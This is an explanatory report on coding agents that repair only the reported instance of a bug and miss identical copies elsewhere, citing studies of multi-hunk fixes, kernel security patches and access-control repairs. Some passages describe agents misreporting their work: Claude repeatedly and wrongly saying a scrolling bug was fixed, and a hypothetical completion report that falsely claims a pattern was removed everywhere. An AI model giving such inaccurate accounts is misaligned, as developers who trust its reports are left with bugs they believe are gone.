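# Why coding agents fix only the instance they are shown and miss identical bugs elsewhere in a codebase

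## A bug fixed in one place and left in others

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to search, read, edit and test code. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. A developer gives the agent a bug report, and the agent edits the files and describes what it did. Developers complain that the agent often fixes the bug in the place the report pointed to and leaves the same mistake elsewhere in the codebase (the program's full source code). The developer has no reason to keep looking because they believe the bug is gone.

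Antonio Zhu, in *AI Fixed The Bug. Then I Found Two More Just Like It*, describes this happening in a project he was building with AI. He had a rule that the program must store every amount of money as a whole number of cents. The usual alternative, floating point, holds fractions as binary approximations, and the approximations go slightly wrong. Multiplying 19.99 by 100 gives 1998.9999999999998, which turns into 1998 cents if the program then drops the fraction. Zhu had documented the rule, and the project had helper functions that converted between the amounts on screen and the stored integers. Floating-point parsing still turned up in three features, in these lines of Dart, a language common in mobile apps:

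```
final amount = double.tryParse(controller.text) ?? 0.0;
final price = double.tryParse(priceInput.text);
final currentPrice = double.parse(apiResponse['price']);
```

All three lines produce a floating-point number instead of cents. When the text is not a number, the first line substitutes zero, the second passes on an empty value, and the third, which takes its text from another service's reply, stops with an error. Zhu reported the first bug and the AI fixed it. The second appeared three days later, and the third two weeks after that. Each fix was correct but changed only the place he had reported.

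The same thing happened with other bugs in the project. After the AI fixed a race condition (a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first), Zhu found two more places with the same structure. He also found four more error messages that leaked internal details to users, and five more database writes that lacked an invalidation call, which marks stored data as out of date.

The reported instance is the place that a user, reviewer or issue points to. A sibling is another place in the same codebase that contains the same mistake and needs the same kind of fix, even if its text differs slightly, as Zhu's third line does. A single-instance fix correctly repairs the reported instance but leaves existing siblings untouched.

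This account comes from one developer, Zhu, who doesn't name the tool or the model or say how many bugs turned out to occur in only one place. A bigger problem is that each of the money mistakes arose while the AI was building a new feature, so the second and third lines may not have existed when it fixed the first. In that case no search could have found them, and the AI's fault was making the same mistake again. The other eleven places are better evidence because Zhu describes them as already in the code when he found them, but he doesn't give dates for those either.

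Others besides Zhu have described similar failures. htmx's *Working with AI* recounts a bug in the parser for hyperscript, a small scripting language. The AI's first proposal would have solved the user's immediate problem but still failed for anyone who put the web address in a variable, so the developer rejected it as too specific. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* describes AI-written patches that may block the malicious input in the prompt but leave the underlying flaw. Both are incomplete fixes, but they leave another path to the same flaw, not necessarily a second copy of it. A trade-press report on the 1Password study, eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, comes closer to Zhu's case. It says the models often overlooked similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the application.

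### How a coding agent works on a bug report

Zhu says nothing about his tool, which matters because some AI coding assistants see only the file that the developer has open and cannot find a sibling bug in another file. A coding agent has search tools and access to the whole project, so when it misses a sibling, the cause must be in how the agent works.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides a bug fix into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. If asked to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. A test is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the result against the expected one.

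Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how those steps work. Codex combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools into one long text, the prompt. The model answers with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls, until the model answers with a message instead.

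The software that does all this around the model is called the harness, and it supplies the model's tools, standing instructions and limits. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, a study of 255 bug reports about agent software, argues that the harness and the model's responses together shape what an agent does. So when an agent doesn't search for other copies of a bug, either the harness or the model may be the cause.

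The prompt also has a maximum length, called the context window. A large codebase does not fit inside it, so the model works from the files and search results the agent has pulled in so far. When the window fills up, the harness replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. A rule like Zhu's about cents is safer in a standing file, such as the CLAUDE.md file that Claude Code loads in every session. Claude Code also saves its own notes and loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of a session, so Zhu's statement that the AI has no memory of earlier fixes because every session starts fresh is not quite true of it. But a note helps the agent fix other instances of a bug only if an earlier session recorded the pattern.

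The agent's edits form a patch, a list of the lines it removed and added in each file. Each contiguous block of changed lines is a hunk. Repairing Zhu's first line takes one hunk, and repairing all three takes three. Programmers call a bug that needs several hunks a multi-hunk bug, whether or not the hunks are similar. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four agents on multi-hunk bugs and checked whether each agent changed at least all the files that the human developers had changed. Codex did so for 75% of the bugs, Claude Code for 66%, Gemini-cli for 49% and Qwen Code for 40%. Newer agents may well do better. A missed file may also have needed a quite different edit, so the figures measure how well agents find every file that a repair must change, which is a broader skill than finding copies of a bug.

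The run ends with a completion report, in which the agent says what it did and whether the task is done. Bolin notes that every turn ends with a message to the user, and that the work is then complete from the agent's side. The model decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and the user checks the result afterwards. Benchmark runs may include hardly any report. Under EvalScope's *SWE-bench Verified Mini Agentic*, for example, the model submits its patch after a fixed string that marks the task as complete.

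Two Anthropic product pages, *Claude Code* and the French-language *Accélérer les tâches les plus importantes*, show parts of a demonstration run. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues for a financial analysis project and fix the relevant ones. The agent lists the issues and opens number 234, which concerns unused code in a file named route.ts. It removes 67 lines from the file and adds three. It then searches for remaining mentions of `fileData`, the main name in the issue, and finds none. After running an automatic style check and a build, it moves on to save the change.

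So an agent can search again after an edit without a separate request. The example comes from marketing material and doesn't show how often this happens. The search covered one folder and one exact name, which suited an issue about a single file, and the agent claimed only that route.ts was clean. It would not have found unused code under any other name.

### What counts as the failure

Fixing a bug in only one place can be acceptable, and sometimes it is what the user wants. The failure that Zhu's title points to has three parts: the agent fixes one instance, doesn't search for others, and says or implies in its completion report that the problem is gone. These don't always occur together, and which ones are present matters in practice.

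Suppose an agent repairs the first of Zhu's three lines, searches the project, and lists the other two for him to decide about. The repair is local, but he has lost nothing. A second agent might skip the search but say that it changed one input field and did not check the other features, so Zhu knows what remains to be done. A third agent might search for `double.tryParse`, repair the two lines that contain it, and report that it has removed floating-point parsing from the project. That report is false, because the remaining line uses `double.parse`. A user who reads only the closing messages could easily trust the third agent most.

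Zhu's account supports the first part of this definition well. He says that the AI did not search the rest of the project, but he shows no log of its actions, so he may have inferred this from what it left unfixed. He gives no direct evidence about the completion report because he does not quote one. He says only that with AI handling the fix "everything feels handled".

Several other faults can leave a user with a bug after the agent has finished. The most familiar is the wrong fix, in which the reported instance stays broken. The developer Dan Abramov asked Claude to repair a page that did not scroll properly. Claude rewrote some conditions, switched from smooth to instant scrolling, then tried a few other things, and each time it wrongly said the problem was solved. Adam Wespiser (2026) saw wrong fixes in a small trial of 21 bugs, in which the agent got only the text of the issue. It solved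 12 with the first model and 13 with Claude Opus 4.7, and failed on the same eight bugs with both. In the cases he describes, the agent made a reasonable local change without understanding enough of how the system behaved. These fixes were local, as single-instance fixes are, but searching for copies of the bug would not have helped because the agent had no correct repair to apply to them.

An agent can also stop partway through a single repair. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark of successive bugs in the same project, reports two cases. In one, the agent's whole patch was a throwaway script that reproduced the bug, and the agent never changed the file that needed fixing. In the other, the developers' fix spanned four files, but the agent edited only two of them and the bug remained. A single-instance fix, by contrast, corrects the reported instance and passes any test written for it.

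The last neighbouring problem is the new defect, which matters here because of the doubt over Zhu's money example. For *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of changes from open-source projects. In each pair, the first change did its job but introduced a defect that the second later repaired. The researchers gave agents only the first task, then tested the result for both the task and the defect. Averaged over eleven models, agents completed the task in 60.7% of cases, but did so without introducing the defect in only 14.8%. When the researchers told the models about the defect, the average success rate rose to 91.2%. The agents could mostly handle the defect once told about it, but often failed to recognise it themselves. This may also apply to sibling bugs, but the study concerns defects in code that the agent is writing. An agent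 that has just fixed a bug has an easier job because it already knows what the mistake looks like and only has to look for it elsewhere.

### Three possible explanations

Zhu's diagnosis is "a failure of scope". On this explanation, the agent reads a report about one input field as a request to change only that field. Such a narrow reading can be reasonable, since Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) found that edits going beyond the reported problem sometimes broke working code. If a narrow reading is the main cause, naming every copy in the request should prevent most of the failures.

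Agents may instead stop at the first instance because tests and training don't reward them for going further. A test for the reported instance passes once that instance is fixed, and if no test covers the others, an agent that fixes them all scores no better than one that stops after the first. In more than 70% of Imbue's trials, a round of AI review and repair left the score unchanged, although the reviewer had flagged genuine issues and the fixer had made real changes. One of those repairs set a flag that the original code had never set, an omission that had made the program redo its start-up work on every call. If agents have learned to treat passing tests as the end of the task, they should tend to stop there even when the user plainly wants more.

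The timing of the agent's search may also explain why it misses copies of a bug. In the sequence Anthropic describes, the agent searches before it edits, in order to locate the reported bug. At that point it may not yet know what the mistake is, so it cannot look for others like it. By the time it does know, it is editing and running tests, and nothing in the loop requires it to search again. If this explanation is right, an agent could understand that the user wants every copy fixed and still miss some, and a second search for the faulty pattern after the repair should find copies that the first one missed.

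## What makes two bugs the same, and why software contains copies

A sibling contains the same mistake as the reported instance, but its code can look quite different. Whether a search finds the sibling depends largely on how different it looks.

A group of bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows the range. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, describe a flaw in the drivers for digital television hardware (a driver is the software that operates a particular device). These drivers handle short commands called DiSEqC messages. A message has room for six bytes and carries a number, `msg_len`, that gives its length. If a driver accepts a message that claims to be longer, it can run past the end of the message into other memory. Some drivers compared the length with 15, which is far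 too high:

```
if (d->msg_len > 15)
    return -EINVAL;
```

The second line refuses the message. The repair replaces 15 with `sizeof(d->msg)`, the real size of the space.

### From identical text to no text at all

Suppose another driver contains an exact copy of these two lines. A search for the faulty line will find it. Researchers call similar pieces of code clones and sort them into four standard types. An exact copy is a Type 1 clone, and so is a copy that differs only in spacing or comments.

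The author of another driver may have called the message `m`:

```
if (m->msg_len > 15)
    return -EINVAL;
```

This copy has renamed variables, so it is a Type 2 clone, in which names, fixed values and data types may all differ. A search for the whole original line misses it, but a search for `msg_len > 15` would find it.

A driver can also break the rule in different code. This one shortens a long message instead of refusing it:

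```
len = min(m->msg_len, 15);
memcpy(buf, m->msg, len);
```

The limit is still 15, which is wrong, but searching for the original comparison won't find it. The other two clone types cover code that is less alike. A Type 3 clone is a copy in which someone has added, removed or changed lines, and a Type 4 clone does the same job with different code. This driver may be neither, because its author could have written it from scratch and it handles long messages differently, so that it shares only the broken rule with the others.

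The hardest sibling to find is a missing check:

```
memcpy(buf, m->msg, m->msg_len);
```

The mistake is a missing length check before this line, which is not wrong by itself. Because there is no faulty text to search for, someone has to list the functions that receive such messages and read each one. Liu and colleagues name five television drivers that have no length check and that the original security fix left unchanged. If a programmer made such a driver by copying a correct one and dropping the check, it is a Type 3 clone of the correct driver. Otherwise, it may not be a clone of anything.

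Clone types describe how alike two pieces of code look, while siblings depend on the rule that the code breaks. Two careful people could count different numbers of siblings for one bug if they word that rule differently. For example, one television driver rejected every message longer than four bytes, and Liu and colleagues count this check among the incorrect ones that the fix had missed. The driver never runs past the end of a message, but it rejects valid messages of five or six bytes. It satisfies the rule if the rule is only that a driver must stay inside the message. If the limit must equal the size of the message, the driver breaks the rule and needs the same one-line repair as the others.

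Some code looks like a sibling and is correct. Zhu's rule about whole cents applies only to money, so a shipping form in the same project could properly contain this line:

```
final weight = double.tryParse(weightField.text);
```

Code that parses a parcel's weight with `double.tryParse` is a false sibling, meaning it looks like the money bug but is correct. A parcel can weigh 2.375 kilograms, and storing that in whole hundredths would lose the last digit. An agent that replaced every `double.tryParse` in the project would fix some money bugs and create a weight bug. Even an exact copy can be a false sibling, because `msg_len > 15` is the right check in a driver whose messages have room for 15 bytes. A search therefore finds only candidates, and the agent still has to compare each one with the rule.

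### Measuring how complete a fix is

Let S be the set of places in the codebase that break the rule, and P the set of places that the patch repairs. The completeness of a fix is the size of their overlap divided by the size of S:

```
completeness = |S ∩ P| / |S|
```

If S consists of only the five drivers with no length check, an agent that adds the check to one of them achieves a completeness of 1/5, or 0.2, and an agent that adds it to all five achieves 1.

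The formula doesn't count edits outside S. An agent that repairs all five drivers but also breaks a correct one still scores 1, so an evaluator has to count wrong edits separately.

A harder problem is that nobody knows S for certain in a large codebase. If an evaluator had found only two of the five drivers, the same one-driver patch would score 0.5 instead of 0.2. Overlooked siblings usually make a fix look more complete than it is, because they make the denominator too small. The kernel may contain more than five such drivers, since Liu and colleagues give those five as examples, not as a full list.

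### Where copies come from

Programmers often start new code by copying old code, including its bugs. In 2017 kernel developers fixed a security flaw in memory mapping in the code for 12 processor families. In 2018 developers reused existing code to add support for another family, NDS32, but left out the fix, so the new code had the same flaw.

Liu and colleagues class the 2017 patch as an incomplete fix. That seems harsh, because the NDS32 code was not yet in the kernel for a search to find. The same doubt applies to Zhu's money bugs. An evaluator judging the person or agent who made a fix should count S as it stood at the time and treat later copies as new mistakes.

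People also make the same mistake independently. *A Characterization Study of Repeated Bug Fixes* (Yue, Meng and Wang, 2017) examined groups of similar repairs in three large open-source projects. One author read a random sample of 150 groups and sorted them by what the repair did. In 39% of the groups, the repair added or deleted a whole if-statement, which runs code only when a condition holds. In another 33%, it changed, added or removed a condition. Adding an if-statement was the most common repair, at 26%. An added if-statement is not always a forgotten check, but the figure suggests that missing checks are a common kind of sibling.

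Language models learned to program from code that people wrote, including the mistakes in it. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models repeat mistakes that developers have since corrected, using 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs and their fixes. The seven models tested, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-7B, StarCoder2-15B and CodeGEN-350M. The researchers gave each model the file up to the line before the bug, asked it to continue, and compared its next line with the faulty and corrected versions. GPT-4o produced the exact faulty line for 152 bugs and the exact corrected line for 151. Gemma-7B produced the faulty line for 18 and the corrected line for 34.

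Guo and colleagues attribute this to memorised training data. Memorisation probably explains part of it, but some of these mistakes are easy to make without having seen them before. In one example, the code needed to take `iterator2` from `p2`, but GPT-3.5 took it from `p1`, as the original programmer had done. The researchers also report similar patterns on a newer collection of bugs, which were less likely to be in the models' training data. Either way, a model could introduce into new code a mistake that developers had already corrected elsewhere. The models in this experiment had no tools to search a project or run tests, so the rates apply to earlier code completion and not to today's agents.

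Agents also add copies more directly, by duplicating code instead of reusing it. *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a blog post about a benchmark called SlopCodeBench, reports tests of four agents on 20 programming problems. The problems are divided into a total of 93 stages, and at each stage the agent has to extend its own earlier program. The share of duplicated code ranged from about 9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to nearly 25% for GLM-4.7. The prompt asked the agents only to solve the problem, and asking for tidy code might have lowered these figures. The post gives no figure for human programmers on the same tasks, so it doesn't show that agents duplicate more than people do.

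In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 was building a program that evaluates logic circuits. At the third stage it wrote a 65-line function, `parse_literal`, to read numbers. At the fourth stage the program also had to accept an unknown value, written X, so the agent wrote a 75-line function, `parse_3val_literal`, with the same structure and much of the same text. It added more than 4,500 lines over the later stages and never merged the two. Any mistake in the shared part now exists in both functions, and an agent that receives a bug report about one has to find the other to fix both copies.

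Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab also found duplication when they built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools, using versions available in November 2025. They listed repeated code among nine common failure patterns. In their example, an agent wrote the same set-up code for an outside service into two functions, `fetchUserData` and `fetchProductData`. If the access token changes, somebody has to find and update every copy. The lab's account suggests that agents duplicate code, but it doesn't report how often.

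### How often people miss siblings

Developers were missing other copies of the bugs they fixed long before they had coding agents. Yue and colleagues give the most detailed numbers, although they measured something slightly different. They matched resolved bug reports to the patches that mentioned them and split each patch into hunks. They then replaced all names and values with a standard placeholder and used a program to compare the hunks for each bug. Two hunks counted as repeated fixes if they shared at least 15 tokens (words and symbols of code) and the shared part covered at least 60% of one hunk's lines. Each set of matching hunks formed a group.

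| | Eclipse JDT | Firefox | LibreOffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs examined | 870 | 380 | 1,563 |
| Bugs with repeated fixes | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Groups with only two fixes | 57% | 70% | 48% |
| Groups completed in a single patch | 91% | 29% | 36% |
| Groups inside one file | 70% | 94% | 86% |
| Groups inside one method | 20% | 85% | 69% |
| Groups entirely in cloned code, at most | 73% | 92% | 83% |

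Roughly one bug in six needed similar repairs in more than one place. Most groups of similar repairs were small. If a bug needs repairs in two places, an agent that makes only one scores 0.5 for completeness, so a middling score can come from an agent that never looked beyond the reported instance.

The single-patch row comes closest to measuring how often developers overlook a place that needs the same repair. In Eclipse JDT, a set of tools for Java programmers, developers made all the similar repairs at once in 91% of groups. In Firefox and LibreOffice they usually needed more than one patch, and Yue and colleagues conclude that developers on some projects forget places the first time. That is likely in some cases, but the figures probably overstate how often it happens. A team may split one repair into several planned patches, or withdraw a patch and apply it again later. LibreOffice developers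 used about 2.4 patches per bug across the whole sample, against 1.3 in Eclipse JDT, so working habits must explain some of the difference between the projects. In Firefox, most groups were inside a single method, where a programmer is least likely to overlook the second place.

The study also misses siblings that nobody repaired, which matter most here, and it counts some pairs that may not be siblings. For example, the comparison program matches `if (currentLine != null)` followed by `parseTags(true)` with `if (line != null)` followed by `parseOptions(false)` because the two have the same shape. A person would have to read the surrounding code to tell whether they correct the same mistake.

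The last row suggests that a clone detector would not find every sibling. Even with the loosest setting for what counts as a clone, between 8% and 27% of groups included places that the detector did not match. Yue and colleagues found two main reasons. In some groups, the faulty code differed too much from place to place. In others, the repair only inserted new lines, and the code around them had nothing in common, as can happen with missing checks.

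The kernel study offers clearer examples but no rate. In work finished in 2022, Liu and colleagues collected 26 security fixes that later needed another fix. In 11, the first patch left some of the original defects in place. In the other 15, it repaired the defect wrongly or introduced a new one. The researchers name neglecting similar modules as one of three common causes and list four cases.

Only two of those four are clearly missed siblings. One patch fixed several file systems but left out tmpfs, which keeps its files in memory. Another fixed one function but missed its counterpart, which is part of the kernel only when a certain security option is on. The third case was an incomplete fix in one place, where the developers had added a single check but needed a further condition. The fourth bug was fixed in the main kernel but not in one release of Ubuntu, a Linux distribution. That copy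 is in a different codebase, so an agent working on the main kernel could not have changed it.

The 26 cases came from searching 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect". They exclude incomplete fixes that nobody noticed or labelled, and the researchers did not count complete fixes, so the share of kernel fixes that miss a sibling is unknown. The researchers also examined the fixes for 1,615 known kernel vulnerabilities, looking for repairs that followed the same pattern in several places. They then checked by hand for similar places that those fixes had missed, and found the NDS32 code and the television drivers. Two cases out of 1,615 is a minimum, because the method works only on fixes that already repeat a pattern.

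Older research on ordinary bugs supports this. According to Liu and colleagues, Park and others studied bugs in Eclipse and Mozilla that needed supplementary fixes, and found that developers had sometimes forgotten to apply a change to related code. Other causes included mishandled conditions and unfinished refactoring. Park's team also warned that searching for similar code would not prevent every incomplete fix.

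A more recent figure covers many more bugs but is less specific. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,946 repaired kernel bugs reported by syzbot, Google's automatic crash finder. At least 4.1% of the fixes repaired an earlier fix in the same collection. Some of those earlier fixes may have missed other instances of the same bug, but in the paper's printed example, the first patch had introduced a new error. Bai and colleagues call checking that a patch has fixed every instance "essentially manual" and say that no widely used tool can do it for large numbers of patches.

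### What this means for judging agents

A missed sibling doesn't by itself show that agents do worse than people. Testing that would require giving developers and agents the same bugs in a codebase where S is already known. None of these studies provides the human data for that comparison, because they mostly cover siblings that somebody later found. They show that developers have long missed siblings and commonly do, but not what share of S developers fix.

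Between 80% and 85% of the bugs in the three projects had no repeated fixes. An agent that never looked for siblings would lose nothing on most of those, so its average score on a general collection of bugs would barely drop. A test will reveal this habit clearly only if it uses bugs known to have siblings.

Defining S from developers' own patches is also risky, because those patches can miss instances of the bug. If an evaluator had defined S from the original security fix for the television drivers, an agent that reproduced that fix exactly would have scored 1 while leaving at least five drivers without any length check. An agent that also fixed those five would have scored no higher, and would have scored lower if the evaluator penalised extra edits.

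S also grows if agents keep copying functions instead of sharing them. *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* describes a program written by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in which one change to the output format would have to be made in four places. Changing only one of them would give a completeness of 0.25, whereas changing a single shared function would give 1.

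## How often agents' fixes are incomplete

No published study appears to have counted how many unreported copies of a bug coding agents repair. Researchers would need to take a codebase with the same mistake in several known places, report one of them to an agent, and count how many of the others it repaired. The closest studies measure other kinds of incomplete fix, at rates from about 3% of patches to about half. Much of that range comes from differences in what each study counts as incomplete and how hard its bugs are.

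Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, planted the flaws themselves, so they knew where each one was. They had AI agents write 353 programs and put security flaws of a single type into each. The agent under test received the program and its specification, and had to find and repair the flaws without breaking anything. The best combination of model and harness succeeded 28.33% of the time. But the agent never saw an example of the flaw, and the task counted as a failure if any flaw remained, so an agent that repaired four flaws out of five scored the same as one that repaired none. Flaws of the same type may also be different mistakes. A version of this test that revealed one flaw and counted repairs of its copies would measure how often agents miss identical bugs.

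Finding bugs without an example is very hard for agents. When *PROBE* (2026) asked agents to audit whole codebases, the agents found under 1% of the bugs that the maintainers fixed. With a dedicated harness, the best configuration found 20.8%. *Active-SWE* (2026) also tests agents without a bug report. Neither benchmark gives the agent a known instance of a bug to work from, so neither measures how many other instances it would miss after fixing one.

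### Access checks missing in several places

The closest figures come from *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from the kernel study. Broken access control means a web application lets people read or change things they have no right to. The usual repair is to add or correct a permission check, and several functions may need the same check.

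One study tested Claude Code (with Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) three times on each of 46 real vulnerabilities from six web applications. After each run, the researchers replayed the attack on the patched application and checked that legitimate users could still do their work. Claude Code's patches stopped the attack and kept the application working for those users in 79% of runs, and Codex's did so in 77%.

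The researchers also recorded why patches failed a test, using four categories. One category, coverage, is for patches that leave open another place or route that shares the cause of the vulnerability. This happened in 9.0% of the Claude Code patches that applied and compiled (12 of 133) and 3.0% of the Codex patches (4 of 132). The 12 Claude Code patches were half of the 24 that failed a test. An AI model assigned the categories, but three doctoral students checked a sample of 108 patches, and their majority view matched all of its coverage labels.

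These percentages may include failures other than missed siblings, because a vulnerability description can name several affected functions and the agent may have left one of those unfixed. The percentages are also probably too low, because the researchers counted every patch that passed both tests as complete. A patch could pass while leaving the same flaw in another function if the replayed attack didn't use that function.

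The researchers found one such function in Apache InLong, a system for moving data between other systems. The original vulnerability let a user delete someone else's data source by changing the identifier in a request. The functions for stopping and restarting a source lacked the same permission check, and the official 2023 fix added it to all three. Many of the AI-written patches also added the check to a fourth function, `forceDelete`, which deletes every source in a given group and stream. The researchers confirmed that attackers could exploit the missing check in `forceDelete`, and the maintainers added it in June 2026, three years after their first fix.

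If those four functions are the only siblings, the official fix had a completeness of 0.75 and the broader AI patches scored 1. Nobody had told the models to look at `forceDelete`, so models can repair unreported siblings without a separate request. But `forceDelete` was easy to find, because it is in the same file as the reported function and has almost the same name. The paper says that "many" patches included it but gives no number. Patches that left it unfixed still counted as complete, which is one reason to treat the 9% and 3% as minimums.

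Unlike the older research on human developers, the study also compares agents and people on the same bugs. The maintainers' official patches for two of the 46 vulnerabilities, or 4.3%, failed the replayed attack because of incomplete coverage, a rate between those of Codex and Claude Code. The counts are too small to rank the three, but there is no sign in them that agents are much worse than people at covering every affected place. Most of these vulnerabilities became public around 2022, so their fixes could be in the models' training data and may have helped the agents. The researchers found almost no exact copies of the official patches, which makes memorization less likely to explain the whole result.

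Liu, He and colleagues also tested eight models outside a full agent harness. When the models could see only the files that the official patch had changed, and could correct patches that did not apply, 16.6% of their usable patches failed on coverage. When they could also request any other file in the project, 5.6% did. Even with restricted access, the models often had the code they failed to fix. Access to other files may have helped them identify which functions needed the check by showing how the rest of the application handled permissions.

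### Bugs that need edits in several places

*Beyond Accuracy*, the study of multi-hunk bugs, is larger. Its collection, PolyHunk, has 404 bugs, 372 in Java and 32 in Python. The researchers ran each of the four agents on every bug, for 1,616 runs in total. The agent received the bug report's title and description, could run the failing tests, and was told to make every test pass.

| Agent and model | Edited every file that the developers changed | Passed all tests |
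|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 304 bugs (75.3%) | 353 bugs (87.4%) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 267 bugs (66.1%) | 375 bugs (92.8%) |
| Gemini-cli, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 199 bugs (49.3%) | 174 bugs (43.1%) |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-coder-flash | 163 bugs (40.4%) | 109 bugs (27.0%) |

The two weaker agents often found the right files but failed to write a working repair. The two stronger agents often passed all the tests without editing every file the developers had changed. Claude Code passed the tests for 375 bugs but edited all the developers' files for only 267, so at least 108 of its successful patches missed at least one file. For Codex, the number is at least 49.

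Some of those patches are as good as the developers' own. One bug, Codec_13, could crash a program when it compared two pieces of text and one was missing. The developers deleted one file, added a safe comparison function to a second, and used that function in a third. Claude Code changed only one file, adding a check for missing text at the point of comparison. Both patches remove the defect, but the file measure counts Claude Code's as incomplete.

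A patch can also pass because no test covers the file it missed. A sibling may then remain, leaving the user with the problem Zhu described. The study doesn't separate these patches from the valid alternatives, and its researchers say large-scale work is needed to tell them apart. So the 108 bugs could include many missed siblings or hardly any.

The file measure can also make an agent look more thorough than it was. In 266 of the 404 bugs, the developers changed only one file. An agent that edits that file scores full coverage even if it repairs one faulty place and leaves two others a few lines below. Yue and colleagues found that most groups of similar repairs fell inside a single file, so the measure can miss unfixed siblings where they most often occur.

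One PolyHunk bug resembles the failure in this report more closely than the rest. JacksonDatabind_103 comes from a Java library that converts data to and from JSON, a common text format. The developers' fix had 26 hunks in 16 files and made similar changes in many places. One of the changes replaced the standard way of getting the text of an error with the project's own function:

```
- e.getMessage()
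+ ClassUtil.exceptionMessage(e)
```

Claude Code edited three of the 16 files. Codex edited four files, but only two were among the 16. Gemini-cli made 51 changes in a single file. According to the paper, all four agents produced partial edits, although Qwen Code made 86 tool calls and ended without a valid patch. The researchers conclude that the agents "do not generalize the edit across similar sites".

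That conclusion fits what happened, but it rests on one bug out of 404, and none of the four agents passed all the tests for it. A single-instance fix normally passes its test, but here the agents had results showing that tests still failed, and they stopped or ran out of fixes to try. They may have had trouble with the repair itself as well as with finding every place that needed it.

#### Why a score for dissimilar edits says little about siblings

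The researchers also measured how much the hunks in a developer's patch differ from each other, which they call hunk divergence. For a patch P with n hunks, the score is:

```
Div(P) = ln(n) × (average difference between two hunks in P)
```

Here `ln(n)` is the natural logarithm, which grows slowly as the number of hunks rises. The difference between two hunks ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how much their text and code structure differ with whether they are in separate files. If a patch makes the same edit three times in one file, the average difference is close to 0, and so is the score.

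Agents did better on bugs with low scores. The median score was between 0.31 and 0.40 for the bugs that an agent repaired and between 0.45 and 0.47 for those it didn't. This suggests that agents can easily repeat an edit once they know where to make it, which would help with siblings in one file, since those need nearly identical edits. But all these bugs had failing tests that could lead the agent to several of the places, so the result doesn't show that an agent would look for the other places without a failing test.

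Similar edits can also score high. JacksonDatabind_103, whose fix has 26 hunks, scores 1.599, the highest of the 12 bugs that no agent repaired. Dividing that by the logarithm of 26, about 3.26, gives an average difference of 0.49 between two hunks. A patch with only two hunks and the same average difference would score 0.34, below the PolyHunk average of 0.45. The high score therefore comes largely from the number of hunks, and the separate files also raise it. The score alone doesn't show how well agents handle 26 copies of one mistake.

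#### What can reveal a missing edit

Sometimes an incomplete patch causes new failures that point to the missing edit. The bug Closure_157 needed coordinated changes to three files. Claude Code and Codex each edited two of them and made most of the failing tests pass, but their changes altered how the program represented certain data. The third file still relied on the old form, so two tests that had previously passed now failed. An agent could have found the missed file by tracing those failures. Unfixed siblings rarely cause new failures. When an agent repairs one of Zhu's money fields, the others stay broken in the same way, and no test that passed earlier starts to fail.

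The researchers built a search tool called Maple to help agents find code. It indexes the classes and methods in a project, so an agent can look up a method by name or search the whole project for a snippet of code. They tested it with the two weaker agents on 82 of the bugs. With Maple, Gemini-cli edited all the developers' files for 48 bugs instead of 42, and passed all the tests for 47 instead of 39. Qwen Code improved by only one bug on the first measure and two on the second. Gemini-cli also wrote six patches that did not compile, compared with one before. Part of the improvement may be chance, because there were so few bugs and agents behave differently from run to run. Maple also only returns what an agent searches for, so an agent that never searches for copies of a bug gains nothing from it.

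Researchers describe partial fixes as a typical failure on ordinary bug reports. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 three times each on 100 issues from open-source Python projects and reviewed the 243 failed attempts by hand. The models failed least often at locating the fault and most often at working out a repair, where they frequently fixed only part of the problem. Being good at locating a reported fault doesn't make a model good at finding the same bug elsewhere, since the report describes only the instance that was reported. The study also leaves out the most relevant cases, because a patch that fixed the reported instance, passed the tests and missed an identical bug elsewhere counted as a success.

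An incomplete fix can also cause a later, correct fix to fail its tests. In *ChainSWE*, the agent left the four-file repair half done and then fixed the project's next bug correctly, but one of the tests for that second bug still failed because of the first. Someone looking at that failure could easily blame the second patch instead of the first.

### One flaw with several ways to trigger it

Security researchers have looked in more detail at patches that stop one way of triggering a flaw but leave others open. To the user, such a patch can look just like a fix that missed another copy of the bug, because the reported crash disappears and a similar one later turns up somewhere else.

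*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Before mruby runs a program, its compiler translates the program into simple instructions. If a function call has 15 or more arguments (the values passed to the function), the compiler should pack them into a list. In one situation, the compiler used the wrong limit and left 15 arguments unpacked. The code that ran the instructions then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it should not have.

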